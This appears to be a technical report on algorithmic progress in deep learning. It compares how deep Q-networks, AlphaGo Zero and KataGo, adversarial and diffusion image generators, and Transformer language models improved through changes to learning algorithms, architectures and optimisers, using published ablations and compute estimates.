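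In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues got Q-learning to work with a deep network. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, takes the last four screen frames, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and outputs one value for each joystick action. They used the same network and settings for all seven games they tried, and DQN beat earlier learning programs at six and a human expert at three.

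The developers stabilised training with a replay memory, which holds the program's last million experiences, each made up of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. The program trains on random draws from this memory, which vary more than consecutive frames, and it can learn from each experience many times. The memory also keeps the program from training almost entirely on the left side of the screen when it is mostly choosing to move left. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely when the developers switched replay off.

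A second version of DQN, published in *Nature* in 2015, added a target network. This is an older copy of the network, with weights w⁻, which computes the targets:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; w⁻)

The program refreshes the copy only at intervals. The states s and s′ usually look alike, so an update that raises Q(s, a) tends to raise the values at s′ too. Without the copy, the target would therefore keep moving away from Q(s, a).

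Deep Q-learning's advance was to make existing methods work together on raw pixels. Q-learning was over 20 years old, and experience replay dated from 1992. The optimiser, RMSProp, came from a 2012 lecture course and scales its steps much as Adam does. The convolutional layers and rectified units came from image recognition, and the group cropped the Atari frames to squares because the AlexNet code they reused required it. Better networks had helped an old learning algorithm succeed, which is the reverse of a new learning algorithm speeding up progress in networks and optimisers.

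### Six additions to DQN

Over the next two and a half years, researchers worked on DQN's weaknesses one at a time. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six of the resulting additions in one program.

Double Q-learning reduces an upward bias in the target. If ten actions are all worth 0 and their estimates contain random errors, the highest estimate will probably be above 0, and the target uses that estimate. In double Q-learning, the current network chooses the action and the target network estimates its value, so the same error is less likely to affect both steps.

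**Prioritised replay** draws an experience more often if the network's estimate was far from the target, since there is probably more to learn from it.

**Multi-step learning** adds up several actual rewards before relying on an estimate. With three steps, as in Rainbow, the target is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ · max Q(s₃, a′), where s₃ is the situation three steps later. Rewards then affect the value estimates for earlier decisions sooner.

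**Distributional learning** predicts the probability of each of 51 possible returns between −10 and 10, whereas plain Q-learning predicts only the average. An action that always earns 5 has the same average as one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, but a distributional network learns to distinguish them.

**Dueling networks** split into two branches. One estimates the value of the situation, v(s), and the other estimates how much better or worse each action is than the average action. In many frames the choice of action hardly matters, and this design can learn the situation's value without relearning it for every action.

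**Noisy layers** add random noise to the network's weights and learn how strong that noise should be. The noise makes the program try different actions. Plain DQN instead takes a random action every so often.

Four of these additions change what the network learns from, so they belong to the learning algorithm. Only dueling networks and noisy layers change the architecture, and the noise is meant to make the agent's experience more varied. DQN's median score over 57 games was 79% and Rainbow's was 223%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human expert is 100%.

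| Addition | Part of the system | DQN with the addition | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | Learning algorithm | 117% | Small |
| Prioritised replay | Learning algorithm | 140% (with double Q-learning) | Large drop |
| Multi-step learning | Learning algorithm | No comparable score | Large drop |
| Distributional learning | Learning algorithm | 164% | Drop, but only after 40 million frames |
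| Dueling network | Architecture | 151% (with double Q-learning) | No significant difference |
| Noisy layers | Architecture | 118% | Drop overall, with gains in some games |

Rainbow matched DQN's best score after 7 million frames, while DQN had trained for 200 million, a ratio of about 29 to 1. Training for 7 million frames took under 10 hours on one GPU, compared with about 10 days for a full run. The time per frame differed by less than 20% between the programs, so Rainbow reduced compute by nearly the same factor as it reduced frames. That ratio somewhat overstates the saving if DQN stopped improving well before the end of its run.

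The dueling network seemed valuable when researchers added it to a simpler program, but it made no overall difference in Rainbow, perhaps because the other additions already provided most of its benefit. Hessel and his co-authors suggest something similar for double Q-learning, because Rainbow's predictions cannot go above 10, which already limits overestimation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes Rainbow as evidence that different improvements repair different weaknesses and often complement one another. That fits prioritised replay and multi-step learning much better than it fits the dueling network.

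### How fast the programs improved

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, collected published learning curves and recorded how many frames each Atari program needed to reach a fixed score. With DQN's score as the target, sample efficiency doubled every 11 months. Across the four targets he tried, the doubling time ranged from 10 to 18 months. The compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, which is a similar rate, so the Atari programs were not improving unusually fast for deep learning.

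Progress was also uneven. After a series of improvements in 2015, sample efficiency hardly moved in 2016, then jumped again after distributional learning appeared in 2017. Dorner suggests that researchers had used up most of the easy improvements and needed a breakthrough to open up new ones. This would be a small-scale example of the claim's mechanism, but the improvements he lists were mostly refinements of distributional learning itself and combinations such as Rainbow. The influence of distributional learning also faded quickly. By mid-2018 the leading programs were using other methods, and Dorner found no result from 2019 or 2020 that beat the 2018 best on the full set of games.

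Network size can't explain the trend, because it stayed the same across the versions of DQN that dominate Dorner's data. He attributes roughly half of the rise in record scores to agents getting more practice. The largest projects went from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, helped by faster chips and many copies of the game running in parallel.

Some apparent progress also came only from retuning existing algorithms. Researchers improved Rainbow's sample efficiency more than tenfold when data was scarce by updating its network more often for each frame of play. One such version needed 32 times as much compute per frame, so a more sample-efficient agent can perform worse for the same amount of compute.

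Finally, the median hides the games that programs played worst. One of these was Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to take many correct actions before the first reward. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that no program did well at all 57 games until 2020.

### Which gains survive careful statistics

Results in reinforcement learning depend heavily on the random seed, the number that determines a run's starting weights and chance events. Peter Henderson and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), found that seeds, settings and differences between code libraries could make published results hard to reproduce. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes how they ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. All the papers they reviewed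 used five seeds or fewer. Their experiments used simulated robots and a different family of methods, so they don't directly show that the Atari results were wrong.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five Atari-playing programs 100 times each. The programs were designed to learn from two to three hours of play. A reliable median score required 50 to 100 runs, but researchers typically used 3 to 10. One program was probably better than a rival with a higher published score. Two others had an apparent lead over that first program mostly because they were scored in a more favourable way, such as by their best result during training instead of their final one.

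Few groups have enough compute for 100 runs, since even five runs on the full set of games take more than 1,000 GPU-days. Agarwal's group argues that with better statistics, a handful of runs can support reliable conclusions. Their preferred measure pools the scores from all runs on all games, discards the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest. Detecting a given improvement takes far fewer runs with this measure than with the median, and they report it with a confidence interval.

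This kind of analysis weakens the case for distributional learning. Researchers generally considered C51, the program that introduced it, much better than DQN, but C51 used Adam and DQN used RMSProp. When DQN also used Adam, their confidence intervals overlapped considerably. Part of the 2017 breakthrough may therefore be due to Adam, an optimiser from 2014 that was not designed for Atari. Distributional learning probably does help, because Rainbow did worse without it, and used Adam in both cases.

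Rainbow's two most important additions, prioritised replay and multi-step learning, seem to improve its performance, even though the original results came from a single run. The full program did better than the versions missing either one in 53 of 57 games. If an addition made no difference, each game would be a coin toss, and the probability of 53 or more wins would be about three in a trillion. Hessel's group tuned the settings for the full program, so those settings may not have suited the versions with a part missing. This could exaggerate the effect but is unlikely to explain all of it.

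The ranking of the smaller additions is much less certain. A later version of Rainbow in Google's Dopamine software leaves out double Q-learning, the dueling network and the noisy layers. The three remaining additions all change the learning algorithm.

### How search teaches a network to play Go

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned from the games of human experts. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, started from random play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm, which trains the network to imitate the results of its own search.

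For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate v of who will win. A method called Monte Carlo tree search then explores possible continuations. Starting from the current position, each simulation repeatedly picks the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P/(1 + N).

In this formula, Q is the average estimate for the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Early simulations therefore favour moves with a high P, and later ones concentrate on moves with a high Q. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path.

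Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%. The search discovers that A loses a group of stones a few moves later, and spends 1,120 of its 1,600 simulations on B. The network then learns to give B a probability of 70%. The full objective, which training minimises, is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖w‖²

where z is the actual result of the game, π is each move's share of the simulations and p is the network's probability for it. The last term discourages large weights. An improved network makes the next search better, and the better search provides better moves to imitate.

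The search makes the program much stronger. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move, and 5,185 with five seconds of search. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

A version with only three days of training beat the AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. To see what self-play contributed, Silver and his co-authors trained an identical network on human games. The human-trained network was stronger at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. Since the architecture was the same, this is good evidence that the learning algorithm mattered. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which extended the method to games whose best programs had relied on a lot of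 specialised tuning.

### The architecture of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero also had a new architecture. It added residual connections to AlphaGo's convolutional layers and used one network, instead of two, to predict moves and winners. Silver's group trained all four combinations of these designs on the same stored self-play games and paired each with AlphaGo Zero's search. Residual connections added over 600 Elo points, and combining the networks added about 600 more.

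These effects are very large, since a lead of 600 points corresponds to winning about 97% of games. They may even be underestimates, because with a fixed set of games a better network couldn't generate better training data. Because the games were fixed, the experiment also shows that the architecture was useful without the self-play loop.

Neither residual connections nor the joint network is a clear follow-on gain from AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm, because both arrived with it. Residual connections had already been available from image recognition for almost two years. The joint network fits the claim better. Silver and his co-authors think it helps partly by saving computation, but mainly because one internal representation has to serve two purposes. That only makes sense if the learning algorithm trains the network to predict both moves and winners. The first AlphaGo already learned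 to predict both, so the joint network can count as a redesign that suited an earlier learning algorithm and followed it within about two years.

### KataGo's fiftyfold saving

AlphaZero's main Go run used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips for several days. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes an open replication by Facebook, which took about 74 GPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) then presented KataGo, which surpassed the Facebook program after about 1.4 GPU-years. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against it, with both programs running 1,600 simulations per move. Equal search matters because doubling the search still added about 200 Elo points to the finished Facebook program.

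To find out where the saving came from, Wu removed one component at a time in training runs of about two days and measured how much longer the program took to reach the same strength:

| Component | Part of the system | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who owns each point | Learning algorithm | 1.65x |
| Global pooling | Architecture | 1.60x |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | Knowledge of the game | 1.55x |
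| Varying the depth of search | Learning algorithm | 1.37x |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | Learning algorithm | 1.30x |
| Forced exploration with corrected targets | Learning algorithm | 1.25x |

The largest speed-up came from training the network to predict the final owner of each of the 361 points on a Go board, as well as the result of the game. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, predicting the owners gives it direct feedback about that corner.

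In AlphaZero's learning algorithm, predictions of the winner improve with the number of finished games, which favours quick moves, but finding good moves to imitate requires a deep search. KataGo resolved this conflict by searching deeply on a quarter of its turns, training only on those, and playing the others fast. It also forced the search to try unusual moves a minimum number of times, then removed those extra tries from the training target unless the move proved good, so that the network wouldn't learn to play moves tried only for exploration.

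Wu tested only one architectural change, global pooling. Convolutional layers process small neighbourhoods of the board, but a Go fight can depend on stones at the other end. Global pooling calculates averages and maximums over the whole board and makes them available at every point. Wu notes that the general idea was not new and cites similar work on image classification from 2018.

The six factors multiply to 9.1x. The four changes to the learning algorithm account for 3.7x, or about 60% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and global pooling accounts for about 20%. Wu suspects that the product understates the combined gain, because several components were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended, though multiplying separate factors can also overstate a combined gain.

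The measured components leave a factor of about 5.5 of the fiftyfold saving unexplained. Wu attributes some of it to infrastructure and implementation. Some may also come from starting KataGo with a small network and moving to larger ones as it improved. Wu estimates the computation per position by multiplying the number of blocks by the square of their width, which gives the first network 1/24 of the last one's computation. He did not measure how much this saved overall.

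Little about KataGo's optimiser was new. KataGo used SGD with momentum and averaged snapshots of its weights, a technique that had appeared the year before.

### Why the gains mostly stayed in games

In both Atari and Go, people quickly found a lot to improve once a new learning algorithm worked. Many of the improvements fixed obvious mismatches, mostly between parts of the learning algorithm, such as which experiences to replay or how deeply to search. The architecture mattered more in Go than in Atari, largely because AlphaGo Zero could adopt a design that already worked on images. Neither DQN nor self-play brought a wave of better optimisers.

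The designs that came out of this work have had little influence elsewhere. Dueling networks and noisy layers were too specific to reinforcement learning to become standard in image or language models. Image models used global pooling before game-playing agents did.

Improvements to the learning algorithms were useful on a wider range of tasks. Dorner found that using a second Q-network to counter overestimation also helped in simulated robot control, where sample efficiency doubled every 5 to 24 months on tasks that gave the program exact positions and speeds. In 2020, Marc Bellemare and colleagues used a distributional method to steer real balloons in the stratosphere.

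Self-play with search is harder to apply outside games, because it needs a clear winner and exact rules for what follows each move. Even in Go, a program that beats ordinary opponents can have serious weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that researchers beat KataGo with programs trained to exploit its weaknesses, although KataGo's networks had by then received over 15,000 GPU-days of training, about 30 times as much as in Wu's original run.

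## Image generation: adversarial networks and diffusion models

Image generation gained two new learning algorithms six years apart, so their effects can be compared within one field. Adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, produced sharp images but were so hard to train that their architectures changed little for a decade. Diffusion models, in the form that caught on in 2020, were easy to train, and researchers have since cut the number of network runs needed to make an image from 1,000 to one. But most of that reduction came from better sampling procedures and new objectives, and the main new architecture came from language processing.

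### Training one network against another

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks together. The generator G turns random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D outputs the probability that an image is a real example x and not the generator's work. The objective is

min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Training alternates between updates to D that raise this value and updates to G that lower it. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p_data/(p_data + p_g), where p_data and p_g are the densities of an image among real and generated examples. An image three times as common among real examples as among generated ones gets 0.75. If the generator matches the data exactly, the best output is 1/2 for every image.

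The new element in generative adversarial networks was the training signal, which comes from a second network that learns at the same time. This setup is mathematically close to some forms of inverse reinforcement learning. Backpropagation is enough to train both networks, and making an image takes one run of the generator.

A moving training signal is also fragile. Early in training, the discriminator easily spots generated images. If it gives one a 1% probability of being real, the gradient of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's logit has size 0.01, so the generator hardly learns. Goodfellow and his co-authors therefore suggested maximising log D(G(z)) instead, now called the non-saturating loss, which raises the gradient's size to 0.99. Another failure is mode collapse, in which the generator makes only a few kinds of image.

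Architectures changed within three years. DCGAN (2015) used convolutional layers and batch normalisation, and Progressive GAN (2017) started with small images and added layers for larger ones. In 2017 researchers also proposed separate step sizes for the two networks, and some later turned off Adam's momentum. These optimiser changes fit the claim because they made the optimiser better suited to the new objective, but they are of little use for training a single network.

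Much of the other work went into new losses and ways to stabilise training. *StudioGAN* (2022), a software library, includes seven architectures, four adversarial losses and 12 regularisation methods, enough to rebuild 30 published systems.

### Seven losses with equal tuning

The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID. A program runs real and generated images through an image classifier called Inception, then computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the classifier's internal features for each set:

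FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

Lower FID scores are better, and scores are comparable only on the same dataset. FID cannot detect copying, so a generator that had memorised the training images would get an excellent score.

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared Goodfellow's two losses with five later ones. They used the same architecture for all of them, except that one loss needed a different kind of discriminator. For each loss and dataset they tried 100 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and retrained the best one 50 times from new starting weights. The average FIDs were:

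| Loss | Digits (MNIST) | Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original minimax | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Original non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

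Lucic's group found no evidence that any loss consistently beat the non-saturating one from 2014. A worse loss could beat a better one if it was tuned enough and the better one was tuned less. WGAN's average score was slightly better than the 2014 loss's on digits and clearly better on faces, so the finding of no consistent gain may be a little harsh. But WGAN-GP, which did best on faces, was three times worse than the 2014 loss on digits. Three years of work on losses had produced much less improvement than one would expect from the number of publications.

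An important limitation for this report is that the study kept the architecture fixed, so it could not detect a loss function whose main benefit is making better architectures trainable.

### A stable loss and a modern network

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that adversarial training needed such a loss. They write that the popular StyleGAN architecture, without its many tricks, still resembled DCGAN from 2015. They blame this partly on unstable training, which made people reluctant to change a network that worked.

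Their loss scores each generated image relative to a real one, an idea from 2018. It also penalises steep slopes in the discriminator's output around both real and generated images. They tested it with small residual networks on a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image. Training diverged when the slope penalty applied only to real images. With both penalties, networks trained on the standard loss generated 693 of the kinds, while those trained on the relative loss generated all 1,000.

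They then rebuilt StyleGAN2 step by step, training each version on five million real images of faces:

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| With its special features and tricks removed | 12.46 |
| With the new loss | 11.65 |
| With modern residual blocks | 9.95 |
| With wider blocks and grouped convolutions | 7.05 |

The new loss improved FID by 0.81, and the new architecture improved it by another 4.60. This is the best example so far of a better learning algorithm being followed by a larger gain from redesigning the network, as expected if the claim is true. The comparison does not include the final network with the old loss, so it does not prove the claim. The gain also came more than six years after the relative loss, and the redesign used ideas from image-recognition networks.

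### Learning to remove noise

A diffusion model learns to undo damage. The idea dates from 2015, but Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, were the first to get high-quality images from it. They add noise to a training image x₀ in 1,000 small steps. A shortcut gives the result after any number of steps t:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is random noise, and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0. At the last step, less than 1% of the original signal's strength remains. The network ε_θ receives the noisy image and the step number, and learns to predict the noise:

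L_simple = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Each training example needs only a random image, a random t and some noise. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and works backwards:

x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t))/√α_t + σ_t z

where β_t is the variance of the noise added at step t, α_t = 1 − β_t, ᾱ_t is the product of the α values so far, and σ_t z is a little fresh noise. Taking out all the noise at once would give a blurry average of many possible images, so the program removes it gradually.

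The theory calls for weights that would make the network concentrate on very faint noise, and the simple loss leaves them out. Omitting them improved FID on CIFAR-10 from 13.51 to 3.17. The best adversarial network in the same setting, without class labels, scored 3.26. Ho's group used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image and enlarges it again, with direct connections between layers of the same resolution. They took it from earlier image models with few changes.

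The disadvantage of diffusion models was that they generated images slowly. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) reports that making 50,000 tiny images on one GPU took a diffusion model about 20 hours and an adversarial network less than a minute.

### Fewer steps from the same network

Song and his co-authors had a remedy only four months after Ho's paper. They noticed that the loss depends on how noisy x_t is, but not on the path that led there. A sampler can therefore skip steps without any retraining. Their method, DDIM, uses the predicted noise ε̂ to estimate the clean image x̂₀, then jumps to a lower noise level s:

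x_s = √ᾱ_s · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_s) · ε̂

On CIFAR-10, DDIM reached an FID of 4.16 with 100 network evaluations and 4.67 with 50, while Ho's sampler reached 9.99 with 100. Ho's sampler did slightly better than DDIM when it used all 1,000 evaluations, reaching 3.17, so using fewer evaluations with DDIM meant losing some image quality.

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, treated sampling as an ordinary problem in numerical mathematics. The path from noise to image is a curve, and large straight steps leave it. They used Heun's method, which takes a trial step, measures the slope at the far end and repeats the step with the average of the two slopes. They also took smaller steps where little noise remained. On three existing models, these changes cut the number of network evaluations by factors of 3.2, 7.3 and 300. The factor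 of 300 is so large mostly because that model's original sampler was inefficient.

Better sampling could also improve quality: it lowered an existing network's FID from 2.07 to 1.55 on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Retraining the same architecture with a better objective lowered the FID to 1.36.

Karras's group also measured their training changes one at a time. On CIFAR-10 without labels, FID fell from 3.01 to 1.97 with 35 network evaluations per image. Retuned settings accounted for 0.50 of that improvement, a new weighting of the loss for 0.24, and moving capacity to the high-resolution layers for 0.20. Data augmentation and better scaling of the network's inputs and outputs accounted for the remaining 0.10. Architecture contributed about a fifth of the improvement, although the shares might differ if the changes were made in another order.

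### From U-Nets to Transformers

The biggest change in architecture came two and a half years after Ho's paper, when Peebles and Xie (2022) replaced the U-Net with a Transformer, a design from language processing that relates every part of its input to every other part. They write in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* that the previous two years' progress had come largely from better sampling, while the U-Net's overall design had changed little.

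DiT, a diffusion Transformer, works on compressed images. A separate network turns a 256 × 256 colour image into a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers per cell, which makes the data 48 times smaller. DiT cuts the grid into 256 patches and predicts the noise in each. Its largest version reached an FID of 2.27 on ImageNet, compared with 3.60 for the best U-Net. The two needed similar computation, 119 and 104 billion operations per run.

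This comparison somewhat favours the Transformer, because Peebles and Xie did not train a U-Net on the same schedule. Both scores also rely on guidance, a sampling technique that runs the network with and without the class label and exaggerates the difference. Without guidance, DiT scored 9.62 and the U-Net 10.56, so guidance mattered far more than architecture. Still, DiT improved steadily with size, and extra sampling did not make up for a smaller network. A smaller DiT scored worse than the largest one even when it used five times as much compute per image. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes diffusion Transformers as a dominant family, used in OpenAI's video generator Sora and in Stable Diffusion 3.

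Later work measured training compute more directly, often in comparison with SiT, a close relative of DiT with nearly the same network. In *MPDiT* (2026), a Transformer that processes coarse patches before fine ones matched SiT's FID of 2.05 with about one-eleventh of the training compute. This is the closest result in this section to a compute-equivalent gain from architecture. It may overstate the gain, because the last part of a long training run improves FID only a little. DiT, for example, had already reached 2.55 after a third of its training.

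A more tightly controlled experiment found a smaller reduction in training. *Rethinking Cross-Layer Information Routing in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) changed how information passes between layers and retrained SiT with the same recipe. The new design beat SiT with about a third as many updates. A wider SiT, with as many weights as the larger version of the new design, still did worse after twice as much training.

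Changes to the objective saved even more. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (2024) trained the network's internal features to resemble those of an existing image-recognition network. It reached an unguided FID of 7.9 in 400,000 updates, whereas SiT needed seven million to reach 8.3. This 17.5-fold saving doesn't count the computation used for the image-recognition network. But *Self-transcendence* (2026) reached a guided FID of 1.44 without an outside network, in half the training time that Representation Alignment took to reach 1.42. *Semantic State Reading for Joint Image-Semantic Diffusion Transformers* (2026) lists the most extreme result, an FID of 4.6 after only 200,000 updates for a method called REGLUE.

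### One evaluation per image

Faster solvers reduce the number of steps, but getting down to a single step is difficult with them. From 2022, researchers used distillation, in which a student network learns to do in one step what its teacher does in two, and then becomes the teacher for the next round. Consistency models, introduced in 2023, learn to go directly from any noise level to the image.

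Geng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling*, dispensed with the teacher. Many recent models learn a velocity v, the direction and speed at which a noisy image should change at time t. Geng's network learns the average velocity u between times r and t, which obeys

u = v − (t − r) · du/dt

Training can compute a target for the average velocity, u, without simulating the whole path. Subtracting u from pure noise gives a finished image in one evaluation of the network.

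The table shows scores on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. With guidance, as in both 250-step results, a step usually takes two evaluations.

| Generator | Year | Steps per image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep (adversarial) | 2018 | 1 | 6.95 |
| Latent diffusion (U-Net) | 2021 | 250 | 3.60 |
| StyleGAN-XL (adversarial) | 2022 | 1 | 2.30 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 2022 | 250 | 2.27 |
| MeanFlow | 2025 | 1 | 3.43 |
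| Improved MeanFlow | 2025 | 1 | 1.72 |
| CrossFlow | 2026 | 1 | 1.62 |
| W-Flow | 2026 | 1 | 1.29 |
| FiST | 2026 | A few | 1.11 |

The 2026 results come from *CrossFlow*, *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* and *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11*.

These scores overstate how close the images are to perfect. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) scored images with 14 image-recognition networks instead of one, on a scale where real photographs score 1. The best earlier generator scored about 2.05, and the new method scored 1.30. Some generators also learn from features of a recognition network, which can lower FID without making images look better to people. Huang and colleagues raise this objection to StyleGAN-XL.

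One-step generation can still reduce image quality. In *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026), a small MeanFlow model scored 10.00 with one step and 7.74 with 25 (lower is better).

### Which of these gains support the claim

The most impressive gain in this field is the cut from 1,000 network evaluations per image to one, but almost none of it came from better optimisers or architectures. DDIM and Heun's method change how people use a trained network. Distillation and average velocities are themselves learning algorithms, because they change what the network learns.

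Of the methods that reduced training compute, DiT, MPDiT and the new routing between layers are architectural changes. Only DiT arrived within three years of the diffusion breakthrough, and it uses the Transformer, which was not designed for diffusion.

Optimisers barely changed. Peebles and Xie used AdamW with a step size of 0.0001 and batches of 256 images in 2022, and *Semantic State Reading for Joint Image-Semantic Diffusion Transformers* used the same settings in November 2026. CrossFlow used Muon, which was developed outside diffusion research.

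### Why diffusion left so much to improve

Diffusion's loss is stable because its target, the noise that the program added, is fixed. Peebles and Xie kept nearly all the training settings of an earlier U-Net model and saw no sudden jumps in the loss at any model size. Someone who puts a new architecture into an adversarial system also has to keep two networks in balance. This suggests that a new learning algorithm can speed up progress by working with designs that already exist elsewhere, which is a different route from the ones the claim usually relies on.

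Experiments on samplers also took little compute, because they needed no training. With the sampler from Karras's group, one GPU generated 26 CIFAR-10 images a second, so measuring an FID on 50,000 images took about half an hour.

Finally, the parts of a diffusion model are largely separable, which weakens the case that the new objective caused the new designs. Karras and colleagues showed that people could change the sampler, the loss or the network without redesigning the rest. There are exceptions. In *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026), predicting the image worked as well as predicting the velocity on 64 × 64 images. On 256 × 256 images, where each patch held 16 times as many numbers, the FID was 9.56 when predicting the image and 164.89 when predicting the velocity.

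Popularity may explain part of the difference between the two methods, because many researchers stopped working on adversarial networks once diffusion models led on image quality. Huang's small team still reached an FID of 2.75 on faces with an adversarial network that needs one evaluation per image, while an earlier latent diffusion model scored 4.98 with 200.

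## The Transformer and language-model pre-training

Diffusion models took the Transformer from language processing, where it had already been part of a bigger change. In 2018, researchers showed that a network trained to predict the next word of ordinary text could learn many other language tasks from fairly few labelled examples. Today's large language models are still first trained on this objective, which has probably attracted more work on optimisers and architectures than any other. But the Transformer, the most valuable architecture, came a year before this breakthrough, and most later changes have brought small gains.

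### Predicting the next word

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training minimises the loss

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and T is the number of tokens. If the model gives the true next token a probability of 1/4, that position adds log 4 ≈ 1.39 to the sum. A loss of 3.28 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^3.28 ≈ 27 equally likely tokens. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything, and the model can learn from as much text as people can collect.

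Claude Shannon used next-letter prediction around 1950 to estimate how predictable English is, and researchers had trained neural networks to predict the next word since the early 2000s, largely to help with speech recognition and translation. The advance of 2018 was to use this kind of prediction as general preparation, by training one network on a lot of text and then fine-tuning it for each task. This resembles the pre-training of 2006, but with a single objective for the whole network. OpenAI's first GPT model used a Transformer, but other groups got good results that year by pre-training an older kind of network, the LSTM, so the learning algorithm did not depend on the new architecture.

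### From the LSTM to the Transformer

The LSTM (long short-term memory), from 1997, is a recurrent network: it reads one token at a time and carries a memory c forward. The memory changes by the rule

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ

where c̃ₜ is new content, and the gates fₜ and iₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add. When fₜ is close to 1, the gradient can pass back through many steps without vanishing. But the memory has a fixed size, so a detail from 500 tokens ago has to survive 500 updates. The network also can't process token 500 before it has processed the previous 499, which makes poor use of chips that do thousands of calculations at once.

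Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 for translation. It has no running memory. Each position i has a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, all computed from the tokens, and an operation called attention combines the values:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, with aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1. In a language model, j runs only up to i, so the network can't use later words. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb must agree with "keys". If "keys" scores 2, "cabinet" scores 0 and we ignore the other words, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the output mostly carries information about "keys". The distance between the words doesn't matter. During training, the program can compute all positions at once.

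### Taking a modern Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much later changes improved this design. They started with ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. For each component, they trained a version with an older alternative, retuned the learning rate, and calculated how much more compute that version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

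| Newer component | Older component | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block | Normalisation after it | 1.87x |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09x |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05x |

On the optimiser side, AdamW saved somewhat less than a factor of two over well-tuned SGD.

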